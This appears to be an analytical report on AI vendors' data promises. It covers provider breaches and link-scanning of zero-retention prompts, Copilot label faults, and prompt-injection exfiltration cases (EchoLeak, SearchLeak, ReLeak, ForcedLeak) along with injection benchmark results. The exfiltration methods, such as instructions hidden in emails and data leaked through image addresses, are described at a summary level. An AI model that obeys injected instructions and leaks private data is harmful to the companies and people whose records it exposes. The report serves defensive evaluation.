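The intruder searched the samples for passwords and keys to other services and tested the ones they found. Five of them were Dragos's canaries, which confirms at least this part of Dragos's account. Together has hired forensic investigators, says it has found no evidence of other leaks, and is still checking whether the samples contained real credentials.

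Together says it had authorisation to collect the samples. It has since made ZDR the default for new accounts and advises existing customers with sensitive data to switch it on. Together had made no retention promise to customers who had left ZDR off. Together's advice implies that ZDR would have kept a prompt out of the samples, but Faisal does not report whether any of the sampled requests had it on.

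Phala, another provider, has published what it calls a preliminary incident report. OpenRouter links to the report beside Together's notice but does not say whether Phala was one of the three breached providers or which of Dragos's findings, if any, the report covers.

NEAR AI sells a "confidential mode", which uses special hardware meant to stop even the operator from seeing a customer's data. The company disclosed in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that an intruder had got into one of its servers through a flaw in the open-source software that runs its models. On November 8, the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had reached stored private chats or uploaded files. Confidential mode offered more protection than a deletion policy, but it still failed for requests in progress.

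Stored conversations also remain a target. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that a second security incident at the provider Fireworks AI exposed customer data and some chats from the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking application.

### Resellers who logged everything

Dragos also found people reading prompts without breaking into anything. On one inference marketplace, a request goes to whichever reseller offers the lowest price. Resellers listed popular models at low prices, switched on ordinary request logging and collected what came through. Dragos doesn't name the marketplace or say that it belongs to OpenRouter.

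The sellers that Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections. One of them, on home broadband in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts to Dragos's test servers by hand, then tried several of the planted AWS keys. One of those keys had reached the marketplace through a different router, whose operator had been forwarding some traffic there without telling customers. The operator has since told Dragos that it has stopped.

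The researchers traced about 2,000 routes to find out how common such hidden steps were, and found several hundred systems they could not identify. One seller was also adding about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) to every prompt.

A company that sends its prompts to the cheapest anonymous seller probably has no promise from that seller to enforce. Customers of the forwarding router are worse off, because they chose one company and their prompts went to another. That seller could read the prompts, whatever the router had promised about its own logs.

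### MiniMax and the links in flagged prompts

The clearest evidence of a broken promise concerns a Chinese AI lab. Dragos planted links in prompts it sent to the lab's models, and between July and October the lab's systems opened the links in more than half of those prompts. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention (ZDR), so the privacy flags didn't reduce the visits. The same software opened links in prompts that Dragos had sent to American hosting companies that resell the lab's models, so those prompts had evidently reached the lab.

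Moore's report did not name the lab. Dragos later identified it as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which cites Reuters. On November 24, MiniMax said that its security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically visited some of them. The requests included ones that OpenRouter had listed as ZDR. MiniMax said that it had recorded only web addresses and IP addresses and that, apart from the visits, it had found no sign that prompts or responses had reached outsiders. It has switched the system off on the forwarding routes it has confirmed and deleted the recorded addresses.

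This plausibly explains the automated visits, since security teams do scan links and a scanner that wasn't set up to account for ZDR could behave this way. Two other findings are harder to explain. A program for copying code repositories, running on another company's cloud, later tried to copy private repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only for prompts sent to this lab's models. Dragos also saw a planted link appear in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the prompt that contained it. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes.

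Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of that link, so it concluded that whoever posted the link must have been reading a stored copy of the full prompt. That conclusion goes slightly too far if the link came from a prompt to MiniMax, as the order of events in The Hacker News suggests. A log of extracted addresses would also have contained the complete link, so the chat message is consistent with MiniMax's claim that it logged only addresses. The message does show that somebody kept the record for more than three weeks and that people, not just a scanner, could look it up.

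Even by MiniMax's own account, the company kept part of the contents of zero-data-retention (ZDR) requests. A link can be confidential, since some links open a document for anyone who has them.

It is less clear whose promise MiniMax's logging broke. Novita, an inference provider that offers MiniMax models, confirmed in a notice that it had forwarded some MiniMax requests to MiniMax's official API. Customers who picked Novita to keep data away from MiniMax could have had it sent there anyway. Atlas Cloud, which also resells MiniMax models, told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed. China's rules for public AI services forbid providers to retain identifiable user records unlawfully, but they apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Customers elsewhere therefore depended on the companies' promises and the laws of their own countries.

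### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (November 22, 2026) that it had removed three providers from its platform and withdrawn zero-data-retention eligibility from 125 endpoints. It notified all potentially affected customers and reported no sign of a breach in its own systems.

The figure of 125 endpoints overstates the number of proven failures, because OpenRouter withdrew some only as a precaution and a single provider can have many endpoints. By December 1 OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed, and it has not said that they are the three that Dragos found breached. The matching number may be a coincidence, because OpenRouter was also acting on evidence that some providers were ignoring their own data policies.

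OpenRouter is now adapting Dragos's method to test providers continuously. It is also checking network routes for requests that providers forward to third parties, and it will require validation before it restores an endpoint's ZDR status. These sensible steps suggest that until November, OpenRouter's ZDR label depended heavily on providers' own claims.

### How far the findings reach

Dragos sells security products and services, and the title of Moore's report ends with "Your AI supply chain needs canaries". Dragos also withheld most of the names, so outsiders cannot check its work provider by provider. Both are reasons for caution. But several companies with an interest in denying the findings have confirmed parts of them. Together found five of the canaries in its own incident, MiniMax admitted opening links from ZDR requests, and Novita admitted forwarding. I would put less weight on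 the claims about the marketplace sellers and the Feishu chat, for which Dragos is the only source.

A leak rate can't be calculated from the two million prompts either. The couple of hundred keys stolen in late October are about 0.01% of the total, but the attackers took every request sent to that provider in those windows, so a customer's risk depended almost entirely on which provider received the prompt and when. Dragos also focused on a market of routers, resellers and hosting companies, where a request can pass through several firms. Most large businesses buy their assistants under a contract with Microsoft, Google or OpenAI, and their prompts do not travel that way.

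Dragos's findings about large American providers used directly were much narrower. Their systems sometimes returned to a planted link after the request had ended, and one provider was still visiting a link more than two months after a single request to its search endpoint. That provider therefore kept a private link from a customer's request for over two months, but this is not evidence that anyone read or stole the prompt. A search service has to open links, and a web crawler may keep returning to an address it has learned. Search features may also fall outside a vendor's ZDR terms, in which case the provider broke no promise.

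Dragos advises that dealing directly with a large provider gives the smallest exposure of any outside service, though data can still escape through data-sharing agreements or a breach. This is reasonable, since fewer companies see each prompt. But Dragos has not named the three breached providers, so readers cannot use its report to rule out a breach at any particular company.

Some governments prefer not to rely on vendors' promises. Taiwan's Executive Yuan bars its staff from giving generative AI confidential or personal information, although it allows closed models on its own premises under certain conditions. Hong Kong told government staff in a July 2026 guide not to enter classified or personal data into public AI platforms.

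### The court order to keep OpenAI's logs

A lawsuit forced OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs despite its retention promises. The New York Times and other publishers are suing the company for copyright infringement, and they wanted the logs as possible evidence that ChatGPT reproduces their articles. On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this would override its users' privacy choices, but had to comply.

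The effect on a business depended on which product it had bought. OpenAI said the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers using ZDR endpoints. A small firm on the Team plan could therefore delete a conversation and have OpenAI keep it anyway.

The order did not cover Enterprise or ZDR customers, for different reasons. OpenAI stores Enterprise conversations, and the judge could have included them but chose not to. ZDR customers had stronger protection, because OpenAI said it had never stored their prompts and responses and so had nothing to preserve.

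OpenAI normally committed to deleting Team and ordinary API customers' data within 30 days unless the law required it to keep the data. That exception applied, so OpenAI broke no promise, though customers who remembered only the 30 days might reasonably have felt misled. OpenAI said it held the preserved data separately and that only a small legal and security team could access it. Its duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, 2025, but it kept the data it had already set aside.

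This is the best available evidence that ZDR works as described at a large vendor, but it is limited. The publishers had lawyers and a strong motive to find undisclosed logs, which made them more demanding than most customers. But they were looking for copies of their articles, and nobody was auditing whether OpenAI's ZDR endpoints really stored nothing, so buyers still have to take OpenAI's word for that.

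## Do workplace assistants respect a company's access rules?

A company that connects an assistant to its email and files relies on the vendor's promises about what the assistant reads and who sees the result. The best-documented example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches a company's email, files, calendar and chats. Microsoft promises that Copilot shows users only what they may already open, applies the company's confidentiality labels, and keeps the data inside Microsoft's service. Between June 2025 and December 2026, customers found that Copilot was ignoring some labels, and researchers found several ways to get data out of the service. None of these faults let one employee read another's files.

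### What the promise covers

Microsoft's documentation says that Copilot "only surfaces organizational data to which individual users have at least view permissions." Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* reports that Microsoft repeated this when it updated its guidance in August 2026, but stated limits for some external data that Copilot reaches through agents and connectors. The promise also depends on the customer's settings, so Microsoft tells administrators to find sites that are shared too widely and tighten their sharing settings.

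The documentation also says that prompts, the data they retrieve and Copilot's responses "remain within the Microsoft 365 service boundary", the systems on which Microsoft runs its office software for customers.

The labels are tags such as "Confidential" that a company attaches to files and emails. A label can carry its own rules, such as encryption, and the company can write a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. Microsoft's documentation describes several places where labels do not work as an administrator might expect:

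- Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* says that "Labels don't apply to prompts or responses directly." They affect Copilot through the content it reads and through policies on its output.
- A company can label a whole SharePoint site or Teams workspace, but content from SharePoint pages and lists does not display that label, according to Microsoft.
- SharePoint settings that stop people copying text take effect when somebody downloads a file, so Copilot may still summarise the stored copy. Microsoft recommends a label that encrypts the file and withholds the right to extract its text.
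- One label setting kept content from Copilot in certain Office apps but left it "available to Microsoft 365 Copilot for other scenarios", such as chat in Teams or a browser.

Practical 365's *Blocking Access to File Content in Different Ways* quotes that last exception and describes a test of it, in which Copilot's chat eventually found the documents that the tester thought the label had blocked. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Microsoft announced it was extending a label setting of this kind to all connected features that analyse content in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The setting had previously covered only some of them.

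Because Microsoft documents these exceptions, they do not break its promise. But an administrator who labels a file "Confidential" and assumes that Copilot will ignore it everywhere may be wrong.

### The labelled emails that Copilot summarised

In January 2026, Copilot failed to apply labels where Microsoft had said it would. Copilot Chat used emails labelled confidential in its answers, even though some customers had DLP policies that barred Copilot from processing them. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the problem on January 21, and Microsoft acknowledged it on February 3 in service advisory CW1226324. Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. By February 10 it was rolling out a fix, which it expected to finish by February 24.

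Office 365 IT Pros tested the policy after the fix arrived, using a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but could not disclose the content. This is how the policy should work, although the reply still reveals that a labelled email exists. Confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so Microsoft could have run the same simple test before release.

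Microsoft replied that the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see. This is a fair defence of its promise to respect permissions, since people can normally open their own sent mail and drafts, but it does not address the complaint about labels. A company may use a DLP policy because it has told a client that no AI system will process the client's documents. In that case, it does not matter that the employee who asked for the summary could have read the original. An employee may also paste a summary into a message that carries no label.

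This is the only Copilot fault described here that is known to have affected customers in ordinary use. The others are vulnerability disclosures.

### Why an outside email can get past a permission check

When an employee asks Copilot a question, the software searches for relevant emails and files that the employee is allowed to open and sends them to a language model along with the question. These can include a stranger's email in the employee's inbox and a confidential contract in the employee's files.

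The model then reads the question, the email and the contract as one body of text and cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions from the employee. If the email contains instructions, the model may follow them. This attack, called prompt injection, can let somebody with no account at the company use an employee's access. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls this an "LLM scope violation" because an email from outside the organisation should not be able to direct the model to data inside it.

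Permission checks do not prevent this, because the software is retrieving the data for an authorised user. The data must still reach the attacker, though. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison's blog post about the same research, uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for a system that has access to private data, reads hostile content and can send data out. Removing any one of these would stop the theft, but an assistant that can't read company files or incoming email would be of little use at work. Vendors therefore concentrate on filtering hostile text and blocking the routes by which data could be sent out.

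### The record since EchoLeak

Severity scores in the table use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10.

| Fault and date made public | Who found it | Severity | Time from report to fix | Known harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Aim Security | 9.3 | Up to about five months | None, according to Microsoft |
| Label fault, February 2026 | Customers | Service advisory | 20 days until a fix was rolling out | Copilot processed emails that customers had told it to exclude |
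| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Varonis | 6.5 | Unclear | None known |
| CoSnitch, August 2026 | Varonis | 8.8 | 230 to 260 days | None known |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | Cato Networks | 8.6 for one of three flaws | 28 to 109 days | None known |

EchoLeak contradicted the promise that data stays inside the service. Aim's researchers showed that one email from any outside address could make Copilot send out internal data it had retrieved for the employee. The security industry calls such an attack "zero-click" because victims don't have to open the email or click anything, but they do have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. The researchers knew of no setting that an administrator could have used to prevent the attack, so Microsoft cannot use shared responsibility as a defence.

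*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack that required a click. If a victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, Copilot's enterprise search could look through their mailbox and send what it found to an outsider. The attacker could reach whatever the victim could, including emailed security codes, meeting notes and files. *SearchLeak* doesn't give the date Varonis reported the flaw. Microsoft had reserved a CVE number for it by April 30, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), and published the record 35 days later, after fixing the flaw.

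Microsoft rated SearchLeak "Critical" on its own scale but gave it a CVSS score of only 6.5, which counts as medium, partly because the attack needs a click. For a flaw like this, CVSS adds a number for ease of attack to one for impact and rounds up to the next tenth. SearchLeak gets about 2.84 for ease of attack and 3.60 for impact, just over 6.4 in total. Without the click, ease of attack would have been 3.89 and the score 7.5. Some coverage gave 7.5 as the score in the US government's vulnerability database, but The Next Web checked the database and found 6.5 there too (*A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*). The score also doesn't depend on whose account an attacker reaches, so it is the same for a trainee's mailbox and a finance director's.

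The CoSnitch flaw was in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer product, so it isn't direct evidence about the promises Microsoft makes to businesses. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports that a single link could make the assistant read connected accounts, such as Gmail, and send out what it found. A malicious web page could also plant lasting instructions in the assistant's memory. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data* likewise found no claim that the business version was affected. Employers still have some reason to care, because Verizon found that most people who use AI on work devices use accounts that don't belong to their employer. The flaw also took the longest to fix. Varonis told Microsoft about it in December 2025, and the patches arrived on August 18, 2026.

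*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click ways to take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), the first sent data out in an image address, the second in a link inside a document Copilot had created, and the third through code that Copilot ran. The team behind ReLeak had also found EchoLeak, and had joined Cato Networks when Cato bought Aim in September 2025.

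Cato reported the three flaws between July 29 and August 20, 2026. Microsoft fixed the code flaw on September 17, the document flaw on November 11 and the image flaw on November 15. The code flaw, which Microsoft rated "Critical", took 28 to 50 days to fix, and the other two took 83 to 109 days. Microsoft had documented that the sandbox, the closed environment in which Copilot runs code, blocks outgoing traffic, but the block failed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

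Microsoft made all these repairs on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. This is an advantage over ordinary business software, since companies in Verizon's data took a median of 43 days to fix critical vulnerabilities that attackers were known to exploit. But until Microsoft finishes a repair, customers can do little except restrict what Copilot reads or switch it off.

### Headlines that turned research into crime

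ReLeak is Cato's name for three flaws that its researchers found and reported to Microsoft, which fixed all of them before Cato published its findings on December 3. Cato knows of no customer who lost data. On December 5, the TechRadar article *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a "new ReLeak campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", but no such campaign is known.

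The coverage of SearchLeak had a similar problem. The headline of Okemwa (2026), *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*, describes a theft, but the article's summary says that security researchers found a vulnerability. The OECD's AI monitor also has an entry on the flaw, *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), with an AI-written summary saying that it "allowed attackers" to steal data. Counting such headlines or entries as attacks will overstate how often criminals have stolen data from Copilot's customers.

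### What "no known exploitation" can show

The absence of known attacks is evidence that few or none took place, but its strength depends on how likely an attack was to be noticed. Suppose a buyer starts with a probability *p* that somebody used a flaw before Microsoft fixed it, and that any such attack had a probability *q* of coming to light. If nothing has come to light, the buyer's new estimate should be *p*(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *pq*). With *p* at 20%, the results are:

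- If *q* is 90%, the estimate falls to about 2%.
- If *q* is 10%, it falls only to about 18%.

Customers would probably have noticed little. Varonis says that CoSnitch's outgoing requests looked the same as those Copilot makes when it summarises a web page, and Taler calls flaws of this type extremely difficult for security teams to detect. Cato and Varonis say they have seen no attacks, but neither company can inspect Microsoft's servers, so their statements are limited evidence that none occurred.

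Microsoft is in a much better position because it runs the service and, according to its guidance, Copilot keeps a history of prompts and responses that administrators can search. An email containing hidden instructions may also still be in the victim's mailbox. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak had affected no customers. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), its record for SearchLeak, lists exploitation as "No". Neither source explains what Microsoft searched or how far back it looked. If it searched its records thoroughly, *q* could be high, and publishing the method would let customers judge that.

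Criminals may also have had little need for these flaws. Many companies leave well-known vulnerabilities open for weeks, and attackers often need only a stolen password or a fraudulent email. The most likely explanation for the lack of reported cases is therefore that few customers, if any, lost data this way. But some organisations in IBM's survey did report prompt injection incidents, so attackers are sometimes willing to use the technique.

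If Microsoft's service boundary promise means only that customers' data has not left its service, the public record is consistent with it. But most buyers would take the promise to mean that data *cannot* leave except in ways Microsoft has disclosed, and EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak each showed that it could.

### Weak defences or close scrutiny?

A long list of flaws can mean that a product is badly protected or that many skilled people are examining it. Copilot had 15 million paid seats by February 2026, according to Office 365 IT Pros, so finding a flaw in it brings publicity. Cato and Varonis both sell security products, and both mention their own products or services in their reports on Copilot's flaws. Microsoft also publishes records of flaws it has already repaired on its own servers, to provide "further transparency", so its list is longer than it would be if it had made the same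 repairs quietly. Besides the cases in the table, Microsoft fixed three more Copilot flaws in May 2026, each with a score of 7.5, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaws That Could Expose Sensitive Data*.

Scrutiny explains the number of findings better than it explains their similarity. Before SearchLeak, Varonis had found a one-click flaw called Reprompt in the consumer version of Copilot. It reported the flaw in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Taler had expected the business version's extra safeguards to stop an attack that started the same way, and was surprised to find that the method also worked in the enterprise search product.

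EchoLeak, SearchLeak and one of the ReLeak flaws also let data out by the same route, in an image address that one of Microsoft's own services then fetched. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by June 4, 2026, and within eleven weeks Cato had reported another route that used images and Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft's filter for hidden instructions missed the EchoLeak email, and the company's protections failed to stop any of the ReLeak attacks. Controlled tests are needed to measure how often such filters fail in general.

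This pattern suggests that Microsoft has been closing individual routes while the underlying problem remains, which is close to Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made". The Next Web overstates the case when it describes three disclosures in six months, each of which got past protections that the previous fix was supposed to establish. The three disclosures, EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak, span about a year and involve two different products, and a fix to the consumer version was not necessarily meant to protect the business one.

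How hard researchers had to work to find each flaw would be better evidence of whether Copilot's defences are improving. If they needed two weeks to find a way to steal data in 2025 and six months in 2026, the defences would be improving even as the list of known flaws grew. Neither Cato nor Varonis reports how long its searches took or how many attempts failed.

### The same problem at Salesforce

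Other vendors' assistants have had similar flaws. In September 2025, Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's AI agent, Agentforce, and rated its severity 9.4 out of 10. Many companies use a Salesforce web form to collect enquiries from potential customers. Noma showed that instructions hidden in an enquiry could make the agent send out customer records when an employee later asked about it. The records went to a web address that Salesforce's software still trusted, although its registration had lapsed and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars. Noma presented ForcedLeak as its own research, not as an attack it had found under way.

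ForcedLeak has the same three elements as EchoLeak: text from a stranger, private records and a trusted route for sending data out. Varonis found a flaw of this type, which it named RovoBlast, in the AI assistant of Atlassian, a maker of project management software. One click on a link could make the assistant leak data. These cases are too few to rank the vendors, but they show that the weakness is not limited to Microsoft.

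Noma reported the ForcedLeak vulnerability on July 28, 2025. On September 8, 42 days later, Salesforce began to block its agents from sending output to web addresses that the customer had not approved. The fix stopped data from leaving by that route, but the agents still read enquiries from strangers.

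## How well do filters against malicious instructions hold up in tests?

Assistants such as Copilot and Agentforce read text from strangers, so vendors rely on the model to ignore instructions hidden in that text and on filters to block them. In tests published in 2026, the best models resisted more than 99% of individual attempts from a fixed list of attacks, but attackers who can adapt and keep trying succeed far more often.

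### Why a model has no firm boundary

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next token is, given all the text so far, and the software picks one of the likelier ones. Vendors mark where the employee's question ends and a stranger's email begins, and they train the model to give their own rules priority. But the marks are tokens in the same text, and training only changes the probabilities, so a sentence in the email can still change what the model does next.

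In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types database commands into a form that expects, say, a name. Both attacks exploit a confusion between data and instructions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but models have no equivalent safeguard. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote that models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" inside a prompt.

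Vendors defend against malicious instructions with training, filters and limits. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, so that they learn to ignore malicious instructions and still finish the legitimate task. This is a form of red teaming, or attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Anthropic also runs classifiers, programs that estimate whether text or an action is harmful. Its "probes" inspect what a tool returns, such as a web page, before the model acts on it. In a setting called auto mode, another classifier checks each action before the model takes it.

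| Defence | Example | What it rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | GPT-Red's attacks on OpenAI's models | Probability |
| Filter on incoming text | Anthropic's probes | Probability |
| Filter on actions | Anthropic's auto mode | Probability |
| Instruction to ask the user first | OpenAI's confirmation policy for agents | Probability, since the model has to follow it |
| Missing tool or permission | An agent with no means of sending email | Fixed rule |
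| List of approved web addresses | Salesforce's block on unapproved addresses | Fixed rule |

An attacker can search for wording that gets past a model or a classifier. Wording makes no difference to a fixed rule, because ordinary software enforces it outside the model, but the rule can still fail if someone misconfigures it or the software has a bug.

### What vendors reported in 2026

Vendors publish test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared two days apart in September. Both give results from a benchmark run by Gray Swan, a security company that organises red-teaming contests.

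Gray Swan selected about 1,800 attacks written by contestants and ran them in scenarios involving coding, business tools and operating a computer through its screen. An attack succeeded if it got the model to take a harmful action, such as sending out private data or making a payment. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged across scenarios. OpenAI published the figures for the two GPT models and Anthropic the rest.

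| Model | Chance of a success within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

Most of the other rival models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 24% and 53%. GPT-6 Astra improved greatly on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did Fable 5.1 on Fable 5. The ranking between companies is only approximate because the two sets of attacks differ slightly and the test conditions were not the same. Claude ran without Anthropic's filters against prompt injection, while OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on. In 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered because Anthropic's separate filter against cyber misuse had flagged the request.

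A vendor's own tests can make a model look much safer than an outside benchmark does. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported a perfect score for GPT-5.6 Sol against known attacks delivered through connectors, which link a model to services such as email. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the model failed on about 0.05% of the attacks that GPT-Red sent directly through chat and did worse when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. On Gray Swan's benchmark, its failure rate was 27.0%.

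OpenAI was using more than one version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so these scores may not all belong to the same one. Most of the gap probably comes from differences between the tests, since a single attempt with a known attack is much easier to resist than 15 attempts with attacks chosen because they work. OpenAI has since retired the connectors test because recent models score almost perfectly on it. In OpenAI's newer internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor.

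### Public contests

Contests show what people can do when paid to break a model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the best-known early one, which Gray Swan ran in 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The contest drew 1.8 million attempts. In one example from the paper, a contestant got an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records.

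A follow-up contest focused on instructions hidden in content that an agent reads, the usual danger for a business assistant. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Contestants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or about 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

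Although only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, contestants found at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas. Agents using business tools were the easiest to hijack, with 4.82% of attempts succeeding, compared with 3.13% for agents operating a screen and 2.51% for coding agents. More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between a model's score on a science test and its resistance to attack.

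Contestants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that criminals usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound on what a single message can achieve. But they did not study attacks over several exchanges, and contestants had to hide the attack from the user, which made the contest harder.

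Companies have since replaced most of these models, and newer ones resist old attacks better. When the researchers reran a collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes further contest rounds from early 2026 through August. Reflection, which developed Beam, is co-sponsoring a three-week Gray Swan contest that pays for attacks on agents set up the way companies deploy them. Its results should give buyers more useful evidence than tests of a model alone.

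PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on realistic business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor says *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark to record a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company works on the risks of AI vendors, so it benefits when models fail. The benchmark does not test the guardrail products that businesses buy to put around models.

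### What a filter adds against a stronger attacker

Defences that did well against fixed lists of attacks have generally done much worse against attackers who adapt. Anthropic warns in its September card that fixed tests "can provide a false sense of security", and its own results support the warning. Gray Swan also attacked Claude with Shade, an automated attacker that it trains to improve its attacks. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, with and without Anthropic's probes. Anthropic's card gives the results for a new, stronger version of Shade, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched on:

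| Model | Successful attempts without probes | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The probes cut successful attempts by about four-fifths for Opus 5 and three-quarters for Fable 5.1, but by only a fifth for Sonnet 5. Even with them, Shade broke at least 35 scenarios on every model. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, a coding attack had a 0.3% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts.

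Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios that it used to measure the results. A real attacker does not usually know the details of a company's deployment and cannot try 200 times unnoticed. This objection is fair for software that a company builds for itself, but weaker for widely sold assistants, because an attacker can buy a licence and practise in private.

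Fable 5.1's result also depends on which model answered. The older Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of all requests, after the filter against cyber misuse had flagged them, and all the successful attacks came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Opus 4.8 must therefore have failed on nearly nine in ten of the requests it received (56.87 ÷ 64). Customers get both models, so the combined figure is the relevant one for them. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

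Persistence also helped attackers in a separate test of GPT-5.2. VentureBeat reports that the success rate of attacks by Promptfoo, which tests AI systems, rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacks ran over several turns. These were jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its own rules, so the figures don't measure prompt injection.

### Why "blocks 99% of attacks" can mean little

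Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If attempts are independent, a filter that blocks 99% of attacks has about a 0.7% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of stopping all of 500 attempts, so the attacker has about a 99% chance of at least one success. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker's chance over 500 attempts is about 39%.

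| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts | 5,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39% |

The vendor's claim is true in every row. Whether the filter protects anyone depends on how many attempts an attacker can make, and emails cost almost nothing to send. The same 1% failure rate would be adequate in a spam filter, because one advertisement in a hundred is a nuisance, but one successful injection may be enough to copy a mailbox.

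Attempts are rarely independent in practice, so assuming independence can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. If a filter's 1% failure rate came entirely from 1% of companies, whose systems it never protects, an attacker who tried one randomly chosen company 500 times would have a 1% chance of success, not the 99% that independence implies. An attacker who tried 500 companies once each could still expect to break into about five.

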